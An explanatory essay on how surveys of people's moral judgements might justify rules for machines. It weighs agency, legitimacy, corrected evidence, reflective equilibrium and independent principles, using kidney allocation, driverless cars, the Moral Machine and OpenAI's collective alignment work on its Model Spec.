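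Etzioni and Etzioni gave a practical version of the warning in 2017. If driverless cars learned from millions of drivers, they might well speed, tailgate and engage in road rage, because watching people teaches a machine "what is common" rather than what is ethical. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which Kim and his co-authors mention, learned to converse from people on Twitter. Some of them posted racist and misogynistic messages, Tay produced similar ones, and Microsoft shut it down.

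Asking people for their judgements avoids part of this problem, since plenty of drivers who speed think they shouldn't. But the answers still show only what people commonly judge to be wrong. The warning also applies to the Etzionis' own ethics bot, because one person's records show what that person usually does. The bot therefore needs a normative premise as much as the hospital does.

It is easy to add one. Kim and his co-authors accept that "machines ought to have our values no matter what" would make the argument valid. They object that the same question then comes up again, because someone can ask which facts justify that premise, and no facts could do so alone. They are right, but any normative premise faces this question, including the ones they prefer. What matters is which premise has the best support for a particular machine. There are five main candidates:

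| Premise | What it adds to the findings about people |
|---|---|
| Agency | A person's own machine ought to follow that person's norms, within the law |
| Legitimacy | A shared system ought to answer to the people it governs |
| Evidence | Judgements free of ignorance, confusion and bias are a guide to what is right |
| Reflective equilibrium | We ought to act on the judgements and principles that survive when we use each to correct the other |
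| Independent principles | Machines ought to follow principles that don't depend on popular opinion, and findings about people only show what those principles require in practice |

### Agency

The Etzionis' case for agency starts from the claim that machines are tools. A car that works out for itself how much to slow down on a slick road has some independence, but only in carrying out what people want from it. They cite a remark that a robot would be truly autonomous the day it was told to go to work and went to the beach instead. Reprogramming a car does not wrong it, but overriding a person's choices is a serious matter. So if Maria may decide whether to pick up hitchhikers when she drives, she should still decide when the car drives itself.

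This argument is persuasive for choices that mainly affect the owner, and it doesn't require people to agree about what is right. But it shows only that Maria is entitled to decide, not that she decides well. People are entitled to do many things they ought not to do, such as ignoring an old friend's letters. Maria, who dislikes hitchhikers, has a right to tell her car never to stop for them, but she may still be wrong to do so.

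The premise is much weaker when the choice can harm other people. The Etzionis describe an experiment by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan in which most respondents wanted driverless cars to sacrifice a passenger if that would save more pedestrians, but wanted their own cars to put their own safety first. If every car follows its owner's wishes, every car will protect its passengers, and most people will get the result they think is worse.

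People may even be less safe if every car protects its passengers. Suppose everyone in a town walks as much as they ride, and a certain kind of crash kills either one passenger or three pedestrians. If all the cars protect passengers rather than pedestrians, each resident's risk of dying in such a crash triples. Yet each resident is slightly safer with a car that protects its passengers, whatever the other cars do. Following each owner's wishes would therefore leave everyone at the higher risk, which a common rule could prevent.

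### Legitimacy

One view is that a common rule should come from the people who will live under it. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) gives several reasons for a hospital to consider the public's values. The public pays for public hospitals, which gives it some right to have its values represented. People outside medicine may have valid concerns that experts miss. Patients who help with planning can spot problems early, and the public may be less willing to support a hospital that ignores it.

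Only some of these reasons assume that the public is right. An elected government has the authority to set a speed limit even if the limit is slightly too low. If legitimacy works the same way for machines, survey evidence is well suited to arguments from legitimacy, since surveys show what people want better than they show what is right.

A survey gives a rule less legitimacy than an election would. People paid $12 an hour to compare kidney patients usually don't know that their answers might bind anyone. They haven't heard the other side's case, and they can't vote the researchers out. Someone else chose the questions, the population and the formula for combining the answers, and a different formula might have produced a different rule. Whatever the quality of its data, a hospital that wanted legitimacy would have to tell people what their answers were for, publish the rule, explain who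 approved it and give patients a way to challenge it.

Letting the majority choose the principles creates a further difficulty for people who disagree. In 2023, the AI company Anthropic used principles chosen by members of the public to train a chatbot, in a project called *Collective Constitutional AI*. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) welcomes the project as a step towards more democratic methods, and reports that the resulting model performed at least as well as the company's own version. It also points out that principles chosen by most participants would govern the model in every case, even for users who disagreed with them. Those users could switch to another chatbot, but a patient who disagreed with the principles behind a kidney programme couldn't easily switch to another country's.

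Majority support doesn't justify everything. If most people wanted to refuse kidneys to anyone who had been to prison, many of us would think former prisoners had a right to equal treatment that no vote could remove. Democracies protect such rights through constitutions and courts. A system built on legitimacy needs similar limits, and those limits can't come from counting the same majority's answers.

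### Evidence: correcting people's judgements

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want to use people's judgements as evidence about what is right, after removing the errors. They describe a transplant surgeon who was woken at 3 a.m. and had a few minutes to decide which patient should get a dead donor's kidney. The surgeon was groggy, had no time to review the patients' charts, and presumably liked some patients more than others. Hardly anyone would trust the surgeon's moral judgement in those conditions as much as after a night's sleep.

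Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg take their model for correcting public opinion from Thurgood Marshall, a justice of the US Supreme Court. Marshall argued in the 1970s that Americans knew little about the death penalty and would reject it if they knew more. They cite a 1976 study that supported his claim and suggested to them that statistics could show what people would think under better conditions, as well as what they think now.

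Their method builds a model of people's judgements and then corrects it. For kidneys, it works like this:

1. Ask members of the public, doctors and hospital administrators which facts about patients should influence who gets a kidney, and which should not.
2. Edit the answers. Participants use vague words, or different words for the same thing, and forget considerations they would accept if someone mentioned them. The researchers clarify the list and add features that philosophers have proposed.
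3. Show the edited list to new participants and let them add or remove features. The result is three lists, of features that people consider relevant, irrelevant and controversial.
4. Have participants choose between patients whose relevant features conflict, and fit a model to each participant's choices.
5. Estimate how each participant would have chosen without ignorance, confusion or bias.

In early results, participants overwhelmingly wanted to ignore patients' wealth, reliance on government aid, politics, religion, race, gender and sexual orientation. Almost all agreed that urgency, waiting time, the chance of success, age, health, and the length and quality of life after a transplant should matter. Most would also consider smoking, drinking and drug abuse. Participants disagreed about mental health, criminal records and dependants, which means many people would object to the weight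 Maria gives to children.

To reduce bias, the researchers leave out features that participants themselves consider irrelevant. This isn't enough if another feature gives the same information, as a postcode may for race, so they would also check whether Black and white patients who are otherwise alike have the same chance of getting a kidney, and adjust the model if they don't.

To correct for ignorance, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest giving participants different amounts of information and measuring how much their choices change. Awad, Levine and colleagues note in *Computational ethics* that most people have no idea how painful and inconvenient dialysis is, or how long someone can live on it. Suppose the average weight for a year on the waiting list is 0.10 among people told nothing and 0.16 among people who have learned about dialysis. A program could add 0.06 to everyone's weight.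 But that is only the average effect, and if Maria's father spent six years on dialysis, her weight already reflects what the others have just learned. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg also suggest asking each participant what they know, which would help here.

Confusion is harder to detect. The researchers could describe patients by three, six or nine features and see whether a participant's weights change. Someone who gives drinking a lot of weight only when there are nine features may be overwhelmed, or may have a good reason, because one of the extra features may make drinking more important. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit that these cases are hard to tell apart, and that they haven't tested all of these corrections.

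The method draws on an old idea in philosophy, the ideal observer, who is fully informed, rational and impartial. Some philosophers think that an act is wrong because an ideal observer would disapprove of it. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg claim only that the disapproval would be evidence that the act is wrong. They also think that correcting people's judgements doesn't impose an outside standard, because people already criticise one another for being ignorant, confused or biased.

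That is a good defence as long as people agree about what counts as an error. The researchers exclude race because their participants say that it should not matter. In a society where most people said that it should, the researchers would have to either keep race in the model, leaving the prejudice in the corrected judgements, or remove it on the basis of a moral principle of their own. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg say that there may be other grounds for excluding such features, and they require ideal observers to be impartial. This seems right, but it makes the correction depend partly on a moral standard that didn't come from the survey.

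Replacing the public with professional ethicists wouldn't solve the problem. Kim and his co-authors cite research in which ethicists' judgements were as vulnerable to biases and irrelevant factors as other people's.

The method is easier to justify when its aim is more modest. The surgeon could use a model trained on hundreds of her own past choices to predict what she would say if she were rested and informed. If the prediction matches her judgement, she can be more confident. If it doesn't, she has a reason to stop and think, or to call a colleague if there is time. This use assumes only that her judgement is usually better when she is rested.

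### Reflective equilibrium

A corrected judgement can still conflict with a principle that the same person accepts, and then one of them has to change. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls, whose 1951 proposal inspired Delphi, developed a method for this that he called reflective equilibrium. People start with their judgements about particular cases and with principles that seem to explain them. When a judgement and a principle conflict, they revise whichever they are less confident about on reflection, and they continue until their judgements and principles fit together.

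*Computational ethics* proposes a version of reflective equilibrium for machines. Researchers would write moral principles as logic, mathematics or code, and measure the moral judgements of representative samples of experts and the public. They would then compare the principles with the judgements on real cases, simulations and unusual cases that might expose a fault. When a principle and a judgement conflict, people would decide together which to change.

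Awad and colleagues illustrate this with kidney allocation. Suppose researchers develop an algorithm that gives priority to patients in better general health, which looks reasonable. They then test it on patient data and find that it disadvantages poorer people, because poverty has left them with more illnesses. Few people who approved of the principle had this effect in mind. The researchers revise the algorithm to reduce the disadvantage, state the new principle and test it again.

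Reflective equilibrium is attractive because it uses survey results without treating them as final. It doesn't require assuming that either the public or a philosopher's theory is right. It also resembles how people argue about morals outside philosophy, by pointing to cases where an opponent's principle leads to the wrong conclusion.

One standard objection is that beliefs can fit together and still be false. Someone who starts with prejudiced judgements may find principles that fit them, and two people with different starting points may reach different conclusions. Defenders can reply that people can assess moral beliefs only by using other beliefs. That may be true, but it gives a machine's designers no reason to expect everyone affected to arrive at the same rule.

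In Rawls's method, the person who made a judgement is the one who reconsiders it. This is a problem for the computational version, which uses survey results, because participants don't reconsider their answers unless researchers ask them to. If 70% of participants favour an option that conflicts with a principle, researchers can put the conflict to them and ask again, or decide by themselves to disregard the result. Disregarding it replaces the participants' judgements with the researchers' own instead of adjusting them. *Computational ethics* describes the decision as one for "collective reflection and cooperative scientific work", which leaves open how much of the reflecting the public would do.

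### Independent principles

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson want machines to follow principles that come from ethical theory, with people's moral opinions playing no part in justifying them. They use three principles, which concern generalisation, utility and respect for autonomy. Researchers would study people only to find out what these principles require in a particular place.

The generalisation principle applies to what they call an action plan, a rule of the form "if these reasons apply, do this". Agents must be able to believe that everyone to whom the reasons apply could act on the same plan without defeating it. In symbols, a plan passes if

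◇ₐ *P*[∀*x*(*C*(*x*) ⇒ *A*(*x*)) ∧ *C*(*a*) ∧ *A*(*a*)]

Here *a* is the agent, *C* the reasons and *A* the action. The part that begins with ∀*x* means that everyone who has these reasons acts on them, and ∧ means "and". *P* means that the whole combination is physically possible, and ◇ₐ means that the agent can rationally believe this.

Their example is a driverless ambulance. Its designer considers the plan "if siren and lights will get the ambulance there sooner, use them", whether or not there is an emergency. To test the plan, the designer imagines that every ambulance uses its siren on every trip, including trips to the garage, and asks whether sirens would still save time. The answer depends on how other drivers would react, which a researcher can investigate. If most drivers would start to ignore sirens, the plan is unethical, because using the siren would no longer save time, which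 was the reason for the plan. A plan to use the siren only in emergencies should pass, because drivers would still have a reason to give way.

The drivers surveyed in this example say what they would do, not whether it is wrong to use a siren needlessly. Their answers provide a fact, but the "ought" comes from the principle.

People's moral opinions can also matter as facts. In some places, drivers consider it wrong to pull out from a side street without waiting for a gap. In others, they expect it and make room. Under the utility principle, a car should take the permissible action with the greatest expected good overall. The same principle therefore requires a car to wait where nobody expects it to pull out, since doing so is dangerous there, but not where other drivers make room.

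This separates "is" from "ought" more cleanly than any of the other approaches. But the principles need support too, and Kim and his co-authors say they don't try to defend them in the paper. They aim only to show how principles and observations could fit together.

The generalisation test also gives some strange results. A commuter who leaves home at six to avoid the traffic does nothing wrong. But if everyone who wanted to avoid the traffic left at six, there would be traffic at six, so the plan seems to fail the test just as the siren plan does. The plan might pass if the commuter's real reason is more general, such as to travel whenever the roads are clear, because everyone could act on that. Kim and his co-authors do ask for the most general reasons that the agent takes to justify the action. But then the verdict depends on how someone describes the reasons, and a designer could describe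 a bad plan favourably.

We know something has gone wrong in the commuter's case because we are sure that leaving early is permissible. We are using a judgement about a case to correct a principle, as reflective equilibrium recommends. It is hard to see how anyone could choose between principles without sometimes doing this. Even if the principles don't come from a survey, they depend at least partly on what people judge.

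### Should a car spare the young?

In the Moral Machine, people spared the young far more often than the old. But in 2017, the German government's ethics commission on driverless cars ruled out choosing between victims by age. Awad, Levine and colleagues use this conflict to ask what designers should do when public opinion and expert principles disagree. They mention similar disagreements about who should get vaccines and ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic.

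Treating the car as its owner's agent does little to settle whom it should protect. An owner may want the car to protect children first, but the old man in the road never agreed to the owner's norms. Once the law forbids choosing by age, the owner's view no longer counts anyway. The Etzionis would add that crashes involving a choice between victims are a poor basis for the ethics of cars. They cite American figures for 2013 of 77 injuries and 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven, and only a tiny share of those can have involved such a choice.

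The Moral Machine's result carries more weight as a source of legitimacy, but less than the survey's size suggests. Its participants were volunteers who had not been asked to make rules for Germany, whereas the commission had a mandate from an elected government. Also, when Bigman and Gray gave people the option of equal treatment, about 80% chose to treat people equally regardless of age.

A majority that favoured the young would at least not be exploiting a permanent minority, because people who live long enough are first young and then old, whereas men and women mostly stay in their groups. A rule that favours the young could therefore treat everyone equally over a whole life, except people who are already old when the rule begins, who had no such priority on the road when they were young.

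Before treating the preference for sparing younger people as evidence, researchers would have to find out whether people would keep it once their errors and biases were corrected. They might, because they don't reject it as they reject racial bias. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg found that almost all their participants thought age should count when hospitals allocate kidneys, but they also ask whether age merely stands in for life expectancy. The same doubt applies to the Moral Machine, since a car can estimate a pedestrian's age but has little information about how long the pedestrian will live.

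That possibility leads to a conflict that reflective equilibrium would have to resolve. If years of life are what matter, a car should also prefer a healthy person of 40 to a seriously ill one. Yet 88.8% of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted cars to ignore fitness. People who favour the young because they have more years ahead must either accept that the healthy come first too, or explain why years count when they depend on age but not when they depend on health. Some would probably give up the preference for the young. Others might argue instead that a child has had less life so far, which is a reason unrelated to health. No one has put this argument to a large sample, and doing so would be more useful than collecting another million crash decisions.

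They would also have to explain why age may count in allocating kidneys but not in how a car responds to a crash. One answer is that a hospital has to rank patients somehow, and a kidney that lasts only two years does less good than one that lasts twenty. A car could instead follow a rule that ignores who is in the road, such as braking in a straight line.

Independent principles can support either side. The principle that every life has equal value supports the German rule, while the principle of saving as many years of life as possible supports saving the young. Kim and his co-authors' three tests don't settle the matter. In their example, a pedestrian runs out in front of a car while another car is following closely behind. They conclude that the driver must brake, because the car behind might still stop in time, even if this is improbable, whereas failing to brake would certainly injure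 the pedestrian. But if the car is bound to kill either a young person or an old one, both choices violate someone's autonomy. The utility principle can't decide between them, because it applies only to actions that have passed the other tests.

The German rule is therefore compatible with the Moral Machine's finding. Someone who wants to overturn the rule has to argue both that people favour the young and that cars should act on that preference. The share of people who favour the young also changes when they can choose to treat everyone equally. Until researchers know why people favour the young, the case for making cars do so is weak.

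### OpenAI's survey

OpenAI, which makes the widely used chatbot ChatGPT, has already used a survey of people's judgements to revise its Model Spec, a published description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared the Spec with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of whom lived in the United States. All could read English, though they could explain their choices in their own language.

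Each participant saw between 5 and 20 requests to a chatbot for which people might reasonably disagree about the best reply. Without reading the Spec, they ranked four possible replies to each request, gave their reasons and rated a list of criteria for a good reply. The researchers then had a language model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same replies according to the Spec. Its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

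The 80% is only an indirect measure of support for the Spec, because some of the agreement may come from the model and not from the text it was applying. OpenAI acknowledges that the model had already learned from data about human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the rules.

OpenAI used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposed changes. A researcher read the answers and drafted proposals, and separately a language model drafted proposals and checked which ones improved agreement with the participants. The researcher noticed, for example, that participants would want a chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. Internal reviewers then assessed the proposals, also considering safety policy, products already in development, and risks that participants couldn't have seen in single replies.

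OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a software vendor's summary, describes one change OpenAI adopted. The Spec already allowed general persuasive political content as long as it didn't exploit the characteristics of particular people or groups to manipulate them. The new wording clarifies that this permission covers content for a broad audience on any political topic, including a specific politician, party or campaign. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) also reports a revision of the rules on political content.

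According to OwnYourAI, OpenAI held back two other proposals that had public support. Many participants wanted the chatbot to write political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI declined because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. A large share also wanted it to write erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI agreed in principle but said it needed more research and product work first. Less than two months later, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would soon write erotica for verified adults, as Nolan reported in *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’* (2025).

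The refusal on political content illustrates why a preference doesn't settle what a machine should do. A participant who saw one tailored message had little reason to object to it. The danger comes from a system that could write a different message for every voter, and participants weren't asked about that. Similarly, using an ambulance siren on one unnecessary trip does no harm, but sirens would lose their effect if every ambulance used them all the time.

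The survey provided only limited legitimacy because participants gave advice but OpenAI made the decisions. The company chose the requests, interpreted the answers and reviewed the proposals. It never showed participants the final proposals to check that they matched what people had meant. OpenAI itself listed legitimacy as a concern, since people may find it hard to understand a process with so many automated parts.

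A follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), used the reasons that the same participants had given. It collected about 15,000 criteria for replies to 986 requests, and participants rated each criterion from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). To score a reply, the researchers multiply each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, and add up the results for all the criteria the reply meets. A criterion that 16 people rate at 6 on average contributes 6 × 2 = 12 points, while one that a single person rates at 8 contributes 8. They then divide the total by the highest score a reply could get.

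They tested the scores by having 982 people, 685 of whom had taken part before, rank new replies to 140 of the requests. The criteria were a poor guide to any one person's preferences. People preferred the higher-scored reply in a pair a little over 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The criteria were a fair guide to the group's combined ranking, with the scores putting about 75% of pairs in the right order.

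For each request, Hitzig and colleagues also made a shorter list of up to four highly rated, compatible criteria. One request was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted the reply to avoid moral or religious comments unless the user asked for them, and others wanted it to explain the Islamic context. The short list includes a neutral tone, factual advantages, simple analogies and a mention of gender equality, but not the Islamic context. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the short lists often reflect the dominant views among participants. Unlike a single score, though, the full list lets readers see whose suggestions the researchers left out.

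According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose changes to the Spec, dozens of employees have written parts of it, and a group from different departments approves the final version. Public feedback is one source of changes, along with problems found during testing, new policies and new products. OpenAI also rejects the idea that a sufficiently intelligent model could work out the rules for itself, because intelligence alone doesn't determine how to trade one value against another.

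In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised the Model Spec around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. Faithfulness to a user's intent is close to the Etzionis' idea that a machine should follow its owner. Harm minimisation limits that faithfulness to protect other people, and OpenAI still sets the limit.
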